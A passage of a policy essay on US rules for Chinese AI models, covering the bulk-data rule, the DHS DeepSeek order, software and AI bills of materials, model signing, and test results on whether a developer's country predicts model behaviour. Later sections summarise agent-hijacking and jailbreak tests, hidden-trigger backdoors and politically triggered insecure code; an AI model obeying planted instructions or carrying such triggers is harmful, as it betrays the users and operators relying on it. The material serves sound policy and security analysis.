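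### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

The US Justice Department addressed that danger in a rule, 28 CFR Part 202, which took effect on 8 April 2025. As issued, the rule names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers dealings with "covered persons", mainly companies based in those countries or at least half owned by parties there, and those companies' foreign staff.

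The rule prohibits Americans from selling or licensing bulk sensitive data to these parties, and from giving them access to bulk genetic and similar biological data. It allows vendor, employment and investment agreements that would give them access to other bulk sensitive data only if the company signing the agreement meets CISA's security requirements.

Data count as bulk once the dealings between one American party and one foreign party pass a threshold within 12 months:

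| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 US persons |
| Other "omic" data, such as protein profiles | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 US devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as names with device numbers | More than 100,000 US persons |

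Removing names doesn't take data out of the rule. Certain data about government staff and sensitive sites have no minimum at all.

The rule has no separate category for AI, but it covers AI services through these transactions. A hospital group that sent 12,000 patients' notes a year to DeepSeek's paid service would have a vendor agreement with a covered person. CISA's requirements are meant to keep such a vendor from seeing the data in a usable form, but a hosted model has to read a note to summarise it. The group would therefore probably have to give up the service or remove nearly everything sensitive from the notes. If the group ran the same weights in Virginia, the rule would not apply, as long as no covered person had access. The rule would apply to an American AI company that let engineers in Shanghai read its users' health conversations in bulk, even if the company had trained the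 model entirely in California.

The rule therefore depends on where the data goes, and the developer's country matters only when the developer receives the data. The thresholds also spare small firms, which helps with the fixed-cost problem, but they leave gaps. Ten unrelated clinics could each send 9,000 patients' notes to one Chinese vendor, 90,000 in all, without any of them exceeding the threshold. The rule also doesn't cover a person who types his own symptoms into DeepSeek's app, because the rule's definition of data brokerage excludes data that the recipient collects directly from the people concerned.

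### The DeepSeek order, reason by reason

The DHS order against DeepSeek rests mostly on data flows but also covers products built on the company's models. Setting each of its reasons against the clerk's three routes shows how far they carry:

| DHS's reason | DeepSeek's app | American host | Offline machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials can reach company data | Holds | Fails, unless the host passes data on | Fails |
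| Sign-up collects personal data and may fingerprint the user | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Holds | Fails, unless the host passes data on | Fails |
| The iPhone app has serious flaws | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The models may contain malware or other weaknesses | Possible | Possible | Possible, but data cannot leave by network |

Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, points out that some of the privacy reasons for the ban could also apply to other Chinese models and to American ones. Yet an official who moved from DeepSeek's app to Moonshot's could create the same data flow without breaching the order.

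Narrower wording was available. In January 2025, according to Inside Global Tech, NASA barred staff from using DeepSeek with agency data or on government devices and networks, while the Navy told its members not to use the models "in any capacity", even for personal tasks. NASA's memo named DeepSeek, but it would work as a data-flow rule without the name. DHS encouraged agencies to take supplier-neutral precautions until they finished removing the products. Bot Mutiny lists traffic monitoring, extra logging and controls on data leaving the network, all of which would catch a leak through any vendor's software.

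DHS could reply that it is easier to check for a name than to check where data goes. An agency can search its contracts for "DeepSeek" in an afternoon, whereas finding out where each supplier sends prompts takes documents, network tests and some trust. That is a fair argument for a temporary ban on the app, but it does little to justify extending the ban to a model that an agency runs on its own isolated computers.

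### Duties that depend on the use

The other half of the position would set duties by how much damage a model's failure could cause in a given use. A tool that drafts menu descriptions would need no approval. One that answers customers and reads their accounts would need security tests and logs, and one that writes code for a power grid would need stricter tests, review by an engineer and a way to switch it off. The EU's AI Act broadly follows this pattern. It places heavier duties on systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and applies to companies that sell into the EU wherever they are based.

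US Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed tests that depend on origin. It asks the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release, and to set testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers (CNAS, 2026). Officials could run the same tests on every widely used model, which would also give them a baseline for judging the Chinese results.

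A test is most useful when it has a pass mark. CNAS reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. That ratio could mean rates of 1.2% and 0.1%, or 60% and 5%, and a bank would treat those cases very differently. Suppose a rule admits an agent to customers' accounts only if it obeys planted instructions in fewer than one trial in a thousand. A tester who runs *n* independent trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. About 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough. The rule would exclude an American model that failed, and could admit a Chinese model that an American host had repaired.

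A rule that looks neutral can still favour particular companies. If the test required the developer's complete training records, a start-up hosting somebody else's weights could never pass, while a large company that trains its own models could. Testing only how the finished system behaves avoids this. The cost of testing matters too. If a public laboratory tested each set of weights once and published the result, small hosts would not each have to pay for the same work, though they would still have to test their own changes.

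### What cheap open models are worth

An origin rule removes models that people use, and the balance test should weigh the size of that loss. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap". According to Smalley, the companies that the House committees investigated used Chinese models for customer support, coding and taking inventory. A CNBC report quoted on Slashdot says the heads of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy have publicly recommended Chinese models for cutting costs.

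Cheaper open models may matter most to small companies that process a lot of text. As a rough illustration, suppose an open model costs 50 cents per million tokens (fragments of text) and a proprietary one costs $5. A support desk that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, at 3,000 tokens each, would pay $120 a day instead of $1,200. That saves about $394,000 a year, which is minor for a company of Airbnb's size. A coding start-up that processes 20 billion tokens a month would pay $10,000 a month instead of $100,000, which might decide whether it survives.

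Adoption figures also support this case, though some come from interested parties. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that open-weight models handled 54% of the text passing through one American service, Vercel's AI Gateway, on 25 August 2026, and credits several Chinese models for the surge. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the Hugging Face repository. It also describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which brings further adoption. Advocates of exclusion fear this loop, although it benefits users today.

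More than 200 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and DoorDash, signed a letter defending open weights dated 24 July 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let a firm choose a cheaper model for routine work, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one provider. The signers add that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Many signers have a commercial interest because they sell the chips and computing that open models run on. The letter never mentions Chinese models, so it supports open weights in general rather than any particular supplier.

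Its signers would presumably welcome more American open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the United States needs them to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The Open-Source AI Leadership Act takes up that idea. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it as H.R. 10152 on 27 August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*), and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee.

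The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department identify and address whatever keeps Americans from adopting American open models. The department would also assess foreign adversaries' models for risks to personal data and supply chains, for accuracy and censorship, and for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would publish the results with a comparison of cost and performance (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The summary mentions no ban, so buyers could still choose those models, which makes the bill less restrictive than excluding them.

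The bill is not neutral, however. Global Times has an obvious interest in calling it a double standard, but the criticism has some force, because the risk assessments cover only foreign adversaries' models. A dangerous fault in an American open model might go unreported. The bill also defines a qualified model as one "developed and made available by U.S. persons", which leaves out French and Korean models. It is unclear whether Composer 2, which an American company trained from Chinese weights, would count.

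### The objection about trained-in behaviour

The main objection is that keeping data secure doesn't change the behaviour trained into a model. The House Homeland Security Committee report raises this concern about renamed copies. The hospital's offline computer would still give bad advice about the drug, even though it sent nothing to China.

Supporters of use-based rules can answer that the duties on use, rather than the data controls, are meant to deal with secret triggers. An ordinary fault, such as obeying malicious instructions, will show up in a few thousand trials. A secret trigger may not, since the 3/*n* bound applies only to inputs like those testers tried. The remedy is to limit what any model can do alone. If an engineer reviews the code, automated tools scan it, and the program that runs it cannot reach the grid's controls, a hidden instruction has to get past several independent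 checks, whoever planted it.

The case for controlling data and use regardless of origin is persuasive for Airbnb's support desk, but much weaker for a system that must act within milliseconds, where no engineer can review each step. If a single failure could black out a city and tests cannot rule out a hidden trigger, the developer's exposure to a hostile government is relevant evidence. A sensible use-based rule would let officials weigh that evidence, but require them to explain why other safeguards are not enough for that particular use. The weight given to the country should depend on whether experiments show that it predicts a model's behaviour.

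Published tests also help only buyers who know which model a product uses. Test results for Kimi K2.5 would not have helped Cursor's customers when Composer 2 launched, because they did not know it was built on that model.

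## The case for disclosed and signed records of what a model is built from

Supporters of disclosure want to know what a product contains before deciding what to ban. They would require any company that sells an AI product to keep an accurate list of the models, datasets and software in it, and to show it to buyers or regulators. Officials could then restrict a specific component for a specific use, and sellers would know whether the restriction applied to them. Under such a rule, Cursor's customers would have seen Moonshot listed when Composer 2 launched.

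Friedman and Leiserson make the fullest case for this position in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Allan Friedman led federal work on software ingredient lists and now advises companies on supply-chain risk, so he knows the subject well and has some stake in it. Friedman and Leiserson argue that buyers who can see what products contain will favour well-sourced ones, which gives sellers a reason to improve. A company with a good ingredient list can also respond quickly when somebody finds a fault in an ingredient.

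The proposal would first require government contractors to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it. Meanwhile, officials would work with companies and researchers to set the minimum contents of a shareable record within 540 days, then write that record into procurement rules within another 180. That is almost two years. Cursor replaced Composer 2 with Composer 2.5 in two months, so the required contents would have to remain suitable for many generations of models.

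Even a narrow restriction requires a record of what a model is built from. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023 requires government contractors to certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies, which a contractor cannot honestly do without a list of its components. The House committees that want to exclude Chinese models from federal systems also asked for an AI bill of materials, for much the same reason.

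### How a list of software ingredients works

These proposals are based on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components inside a program. Few companies write all their own code. A payroll program may contain hundreds of components from other firms and from volunteers, and those components contain others.

CISA and partner agencies from 13 other countries revised the minimum contents of an SBOM in 2026, replacing a US list from 2021. NCSC New Zealand's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026) announced the new version on 31 July. It has 17 fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, when and with what tool, and eight describe each component. An entry for one component of an invented payroll program might look like this, with a shortened, made-up hash:

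```
Component name:   log4j-core
Producer:         Apache Software Foundation
Version:          2.14.1
Identifier:       pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1
Hash value:       3f8a...c21d
Hash algorithm:   SHA-256
License:          Apache-2.0
Relationship:     included in ExamplePay 5.2
```

The identifier lets a computer look the component up in databases of known flaws. The hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from the component's file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so two people who compute the same hash almost certainly have the same file.

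The two dominant open formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, which the software security group OWASP maintains. Both are machine-readable and now have extensions for models and datasets.

The entry above matters because, in December 2021, researchers disclosed that attackers could take over a machine by getting log4j, a very common logging component, to record a specially written line of text. A hospital with SBOMs for its 400 programs could search them for log4j's identifier and, within minutes, find every product with an affected version. It would then ask the suppliers of those products whether an attacker could reach the flaw, since a program may contain a component without calling the faulty part. Suppliers can reply in a standard machine-readable notice. Without SBOMs, the hospital would have to write to the suppliers of all 400 programs and wait for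 replies.

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the lists are complete. If 50 of the hospital's programs contain log4j and each SBOM has a 10% chance of leaving it out, the hospital should expect to miss five. A supplier's signature on an SBOM proves that the supplier issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete. CISA put checks of accuracy and completeness outside the scope of the minimum elements, a gap that TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out. Buyers can look for unlisted components by running analysis tools on the finished program.

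### The American attestation rule

The US government tried to go further than a voluntary list. In May 2021, after a run of serious cyberattacks, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to let agencies use software only from suppliers that attested to secure development practices. OMB made this a requirement in 2022, and CISA wrote a common form for suppliers to sign.

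Such an attestation is a company's statement about its own conduct. It proves that a named company made the statement, and the government can punish the company for a false statement, but the government has to trust that the company did what it described. Biden's officials found that this was not enough. In his second order, dated 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), Biden complained that some suppliers committed to good practices but left well-known flaws unfixed.

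That order would have added checks on software attestations. Suppliers would have sent them to CISA in machine-readable form, with supporting records and a list of their federal civilian customers. CISA would have checked every form for completeness and tested a sample against the records. A supplier that fell short could have responded before CISA reached a final conclusion. The National Cyber Director would then have published the results, naming the company and software version, and could have referred failures to the Attorney General.

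A provenance rule could borrow two features of this design. Government staff would have done the checking, so a rival's complaint would not have been the main source of evidence, and the supplier would have had a right to reply. Publishing failures by name is riskier, because competitors would quote them in sales pitches, even those caused by clerical gaps.

No one found out how it would work, because President Trump struck those provisions by executive order in June 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). He kept the government's work on secure-development guidance but removed the steps that would have incorporated it into the attestation form. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in industry took the change as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

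On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the secure software attestation requirement. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called the old policy's processes "unproven and burdensome" and said the policy put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each decides what assurance to demand. They may still use the attestation form and may write contracts that require an SBOM on request. *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) describes the change as a move away from a one-size-fits-all approach.

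A signed form does not fix a flaw, so the objection to paperwork has some merit, but letting each agency ask its own questions instead may cost suppliers more. A company that sells to 20 agencies could once sign a single form and might now face 20 different sets of questions, which a large contractor can handle more easily than a small one.

### The European duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), by contrast, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to draw up an SBOM, wherever they are based. Under Annex I, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, the SBOM must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". This duty and most others apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience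 Act* (2026). Orrick also notes that the European Commission published guidance on the law on 27 July.

Top-level dependencies are the components that the manufacturer included directly. The American list of 2021 also set these as the minimum, but the 2026 version from CISA and its partners calls for the components inside those components as well. Suppose a company sells an accounting program that contains Composer 2. Under a top-level minimum, even if regulators treat a model as a component, the company could list only Composer 2, and the SBOM would not mention Kimi.

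The accounting firm's customers might not see the SBOM either, because manufacturers must show it to the authorities on request but need not publish it. This protects trade secrets and keeps rivals from searching each other's component lists for grounds to complain, but it also means that the European duty would not have informed Cursor's customers. Supporters of disclosure want the information to reach buyers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the names of base models and let only regulators see the rest.

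### How good the lists are

The best recent evidence is *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025, about 65% of them with more than 250 employees. Some 78% had started using SBOMs, but only 9% had a mature, fully automated process. 62% gave one of the two highest difficulty ratings to making an SBOM nearly complete.

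Among buyers of off-the-shelf software, 39% said they never received a software bill of materials (SBOM), 39% said they rarely did, and 2% said they always did. While 24% said they needed SBOMs covering every layer of components, only 14% received them. The most common fault they named in suppliers' SBOMs was incompleteness (27%), followed by inaccurate component identifiers (17%).

These figures are companies' opinions of their own and their suppliers' lists. They do not measure how many components a typical SBOM misses. To measure that, researchers would have to compare SBOMs with the contents of programs whose components are already known. The survey also does not estimate what an SBOM costs. It suggests that most of the cost is in setting up, since 74% of respondents had partly or fully automated producing an SBOM for each release, after which another one costs little. Skilled staff are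 harder to find than software, and 28% rated the lack of skilled people a considerable problem.

More worryingly, only 7% of the organisations said they had closed the gap between producing SBOMs and using them, and just 5% named procurement staff as the main users. The case for disclosure assumes that buyers will act on what they learn. So far, the people who choose suppliers mostly do not read the records, which is a reason to have agencies and security teams read them as well.

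The problem grows when a product passes through several companies. In the survey, 45% of organisations said that no more than a quarter of their suppliers met their SBOM requirements. If a model passes through three companies, and each independently has a 25% chance of keeping an adequate record, the chance that all three records are adequate is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. A rule could avoid this by requiring the last seller to name every ancestor model it knows of, instead of relying on each company to pass its own list down.

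### From software to models

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) has no natural place for a model's ancestry. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs in order to operate. Cursor's training changed Kimi K2.5's weights into new ones, so Composer 2 does not need the original model to run. A complete SBOM could therefore omit that Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, the fact that mattered most to the House investigators.

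An AI bill of materials records what an AI system is built from. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a first outline in June 2025, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the detailed list, which has about 50 elements in seven groups covering the record itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. The model group includes the producer, the licence, the training methods and a hash of the weights. The dataset group includes where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it.

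The G7 list is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that it could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act, whose documentation rules for high-risk systems also cover training data and its origin.

The list is weak as a lineage rule because it puts ancestry inside the "model description", alongside capabilities and known weaknesses. A company could bury the base model's name in a long paragraph, where a search would not reliably find it. The list also allows a record to state that one component is "largely derived" from another. That is easier for a machine to read, but companies could dispute it. Cursor could argue that Composer 2.5 is not largely derived from Kimi because most of the computing was Cursor's own, and a competitor could reply that every weight in the model began as Kimi's.

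Friedman and Leiserson criticise the G7 list as too open-ended and propose a separate field for ancestry. They also distinguish a model's supplier, the company that handed it over, from its origin, the organisation that created it. In Cursor's case, the record would name Fireworks AI as supplier of the base model and Moonshot as its origin. An agency that searched only for suppliers would find Fireworks, an American company, and miss Moonshot.

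They are cautious about the country of origin of data, because developers assemble datasets from many countries. They also expect many blanks, since the largest commercial developers treat training data and model ancestry as trade secrets, and they would record each gap openly as a known unknown. The 2026 SBOM rules are stricter and separate what the author does not know from what the author is withholding. Cursor could not honestly have written "unknown" beside Composer 2's base model, and a careful buyer who saw "withheld" would have known to ask about it.

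### What a signature on a model proves

To sign a model, the developer's software computes a hash of each file in it, then signs the list of hashes with a secret key that only the developer holds. To check a downloaded copy, the user's software computes the hashes again and compares them with the list, then uses the developer's matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, offers a free tool that does this.

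If the check succeeds, the holder of that key signed exactly these files, and nobody has altered them since. The user still has to trust that the key belongs to the company whose name is on it and that no one has stolen it. The signature shows who published a file, not what the model was trained on. Moonshot could validly sign a model with a hidden trigger, and Cursor could have validly signed Composer 2 as its own work without mentioning Kimi.

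Signing helps users verify popular models that strangers redistribute. For example, someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 from an unfamiliar account can check whether the files are the ones Moonshot released. But the check works only for exact copies. The copy that mlx-community converted to another format is essentially the same model but has a different hash, as does any copy after a minute of fine-tuning. If a government banned a model by listing its hash, anyone could get round the ban by changing a single number in the file.

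Users of a hosted model can verify even less, because they never receive the weights and so cannot hash them. They must rely on the host's word about which model produced an answer.

### What a build attestation adds

A build attestation records how somebody made a file. The best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework that began at Google. The service that turns source code into a finished program writes a statement listing the hash of the output, the inputs and the build steps. At SLSA's first build level, the statement only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs it, so a developer cannot simply make one up. At the third, the service also prevents customers' build scripts from accessing its signing keys.

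The same method can cover fine-tuning. Suppose a company gives a cloud training service an open-weight model and a file of examples, and receives new weights. The service could sign a statement that it made weights with hash C from weights with hash A and data with hash B, using a given version of the training program. A buyer who matched A to the original developer's published file and C to the copy it received would have good evidence for one step of the model's ancestry.

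An attestation still requires considerable trust. The cloud service must be honest and secure, and its list of inputs must be complete, since a training program can fetch more material while it runs. The hash of the data identifies the file without describing its contents. If the examples were answers copied from another company's model, the attestation would show only hash B and would not reveal the distillation. The chain also goes back only to the first attested step. If Moonshot issued no attestation for Kimi K2.5, even a perfect one from Cursor would reach back only to Moonshot's published file. Developers also often train on their own machines, where they would be signing statements about themselves. Statistical comparison of models and cryptographic records of training might close part of this gap.

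### An example record, line by line

Suppose an invented American company, Northline, sells a support assistant to insurers. It fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba, on its own customers' conversations, and it delivers the weights so that insurers can run the assistant on their own computers. Its record might read as follows:

| Line in the record | Northline's entry | Could an outsider check it? |
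|---|---|---|
| Product and producer | Northline Assist 2.1, Northline Inc. | Yes. The record's signature matches Northline's public key |
| Hash of the weights | A 64-character string | Yes. Any customer can compute it from its own copy |
| Base model | Qwen3-32B, created by Alibaba | In part, by comparing the two sets of weights |
| Hash of the base model | A 64-character string | An outsider can match it to Alibaba's file, which does not prove that Northline used that file |
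| Base model's licence | Apache 2.0 | Yes, on Alibaba's download page |
| Base model's training data | Withheld by Alibaba | No |
| Fine-tuning data | 200,000 support conversations, 2024 to 2026 | No, though an auditor with access could |
| Other models' outputs in the training data | None | No, and an auditor might miss them |
| Fine-tuning run | Statement signed by the cloud service | The signature, yes. The account of the run rests on the service |
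| Software that runs the model | Names and versions, as in an ordinary SBOM | Yes, by scanning the delivered product |

An outsider can check most of the lines about identity, but largely has to trust Northline on the base model and the training data, which are the lines a lineage rule would depend on. If Northline hosted the assistant instead of delivering it, customers would also be unable to check the hash and the software.

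The unverifiable lines are still useful. Before the record existed, Northline could say nothing about its base model without breaking a rule. Now it has signed a statement that investigators can compare with its emails, invoices and download logs, and that an employee can report if they know it is false. Friedman and Leiserson point to false claims law and contract law as ways to punish a lie. Penalties should apply only to knowing falsehoods, and the rule should allow corrections. Otherwise a rival could search a small company's records for mistakes and report each one as fraud.

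The record also helps when somebody finds a fault. If testers discovered that Qwen3-32B gave dangerous answers about one kind of medical claim, an insurer could search its records for the model and find Northline's product. The insurer would then have to test the assistant, because fine-tuning may have removed the fault. The record doesn't describe how the assistant behaves, and for an AI agent that connects to new tools every day, a list of components leaves out much of what can go wrong.

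### Who pays for the records

Critics say that these duties will fall on people who lack the means to meet them. EU Retail Platform's *ENISA SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) covers a survey aimed at small and medium-sized firms, which included 194 organisations in 31 countries. Most knew about the Cyber Resilience Act, but few had made practical preparations. ENISA (2026) lists resources, expertise, time and implementation capacity among the problems smaller organisations face.

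The larger SBOM survey seems to show the opposite, because 23% of its microenterprises and 25% of its small firms had mature processes, against 6% of large ones. But micro and small firms made up only 16% of the sample, about 53 organisations, so the first two percentages represent only about a dozen firms. The microenterprises are also hardly typical small businesses, since selling SBOM tools or services was the second most common way they dealt with SBOMs.

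European lawmakers answered the criticism with exemptions. The law does not cover free and open-source software that its makers do not monetise, or volunteers who contribute code to other people's projects. Hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as selling it. Foundations that support open-source projects face lighter duties, and small firms can file simplified documentation. The Commission may also set up voluntary security attestations for open-source components, which companies and public bodies that use them could pay for.

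Some of these distinctions are hard to apply to models. The law defines open-source software as software with openly shared source code and a licence that lets everyone use, change and redistribute it. A model may not qualify if its developer publishes only the weights or makes large commercial users negotiate terms. A company that gives away weights in order to sell a hosted service may count as commercial. Industry is also unsure how some of the rules apply to software. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists the status of open-source foundations among the concerns that the July guidance left unresolved.

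Putting the duty on whoever sells the finished product would protect volunteers better. Northline knows which file it downloaded and from where, and a program can record the name, source and hash automatically. The hobbyist who published a useful dataset wouldn't have to write anything, and Northline would mark the missing details as unknown. Volunteers would still face some pressure. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to be reluctant to use components without basic records, and a cautious company may then replace the hobbyist's dataset with one from a large vendor with a legal department. Third-party funding for records therefore matters, especially for components that many products share.

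### Who writes the formats

The other criticism is that large vendors, which can spare engineers to work on standards, will make their own practice the legal minimum. The G7 list shows how this might happen without bad intent. It has one element for the producer's security certifications and another for performance figures such as uptime, and a start-up would leave both empty. If a procurement office scored suppliers by the number of completed fields, the start-up would lose to an incumbent that had filled in everything except its training data.

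Defenders reply that SPDX and CycloneDX are open formats that anyone can implement without buying a particular company's product. In the ENISA survey, a third of SBOM generation relied on open-source tools. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used, compatible format, which would stop buyers from insisting on a favourite vendor's format. Friedman and Leiserson propose having an independent civil society organisation run the discussions on AI records and keeping the list of fields out of the statute so that officials can revise it.

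Open formats address the cost of the software, but they don't settle which fields a rule makes compulsory, and an independent chair does not stop the best-staffed participants from doing most of the drafting. If an agency can revise the list of fields, companies can also lobby it quietly at each revision. Lawmakers could limit these problems by fixing a short compulsory core in the statute: the product's producer, a hash of the weights where the customer receives them, and every base model the seller knows of. A two-person company can supply these as easily as Microsoft can. Certifications and performance figures could stay optional, and buyers could be barred from counting their absence against a bidder unless the contract needs them.

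## Does a developer's country predict how its model behaves?

An origin rule uses the developer's country as a stand-in for risk. That is reasonable if Chinese models, as a group, behave worse than comparable models from elsewhere. If they don't, the rule excludes sound models and admits faulty ones. In published tests, a developer's country predicts political slant well but resistance to attack much less reliably. None of the main public tests found deliberate sabotage.

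A bad score does not show that the developer's country caused it. A Chinese model could do badly because Chinese law shaped its training, but also because its developer did little safety training or published the weights without the filters that companies run around their hosted models. The last two causes could apply to a developer in any country. The most useful comparison is therefore with an American open-weight model that also runs without filters, but few testers have made it.

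### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Zhipu

Most of the evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has downloadable weights.

One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read, as CAISI explains. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were hijacked 12 times as often as American agents, which is the gap CNAS reports. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In another test, which used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious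 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These are large gaps, but CAISI's summary averages the American models, which hides how gpt-oss did on its own. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran local copies of the weights instead of using the developers' services, so its DeepSeek tests left out any filters on the company's own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights, so the comparison can't separate the effects of country, openness and safety training. The announcement also carried a political message from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the result showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

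In July 2026, CAISI published a more detailed study of a model from Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers:

| Test | Method | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with known attacks | The best of 31 public attacks for each situation | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated system searched for attacks that worked on each model | Resisted longer than other open-weight models, but less long than American closed ones |
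| Malicious hacking requests | 30 questions with an openly harmful purpose, with and without jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Building software exploits as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Questions with and without jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |

Predicting GLM-5.2's hijacking result from its developer's country and the DeepSeek tests would have given the wrong answer. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 came out about a year apart, in the same country and under the same laws. The most likely explanation for DeepSeek's poor result is that the company put less work into making its model resist attacks. British inspectors similarly attributed defects in Huawei's code to poor engineering, not state interference.

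The American models in the hijacking and refusal tests, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, were all closed. CAISI ran them with the filters that the public gets, but added none to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6, because a customer who downloads the weights would not get any. This is a sensible way to compare products as sold, but it cannot isolate the effect of the country, because the tests included no American open-weight model. Some or all of the gap on biology questions may come from the American companies' filters, and a hospital that hosts GLM-5.2 could partly make up for their absence by adding its own.

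### Where the country does matter

Political content is the clearest exception. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Those tests used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. GPT-5 was the only American model in that comparison.

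The lack of an American open model for comparison matters less here, because China's "core socialist values" rule is an obvious cause of the slant, and the effects of the resulting training stay in the weights. However, the contrast between Chinese and English answers came from a single model. An American company that answers customers in English would see much less of this slant than a newspaper that summarises Chinese sources.

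The slant can also affect tasks unrelated to politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied only a phrase describing the customer. It tried 121 combinations of phrases and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase and 27.2% of the time when the customer ran an industrial control system in Tibet.

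Each combination produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. Chance could produce one or two rises of that size among 120 combinations, but it is a poor explanation for the whole pattern because the significant effects included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, so the refusals must have come from training.

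CrowdStrike also tested two unnamed open models from Western companies, and they almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike published how often these models wrote vulnerable code on ordinary prompts, but not whether the rate rose when the customer was in Tibet. The refusals are therefore better evidence of a national difference than the figures on code quality.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests, tentatively, that training on the Chinese Communist Party's line taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected its coding. If so, the developer's country did cause the fault, but unintentionally. A coding company could avoid much of the problem by keeping customers' names and locations out of its prompts, but that would not protect it from a developer who meant to do harm.

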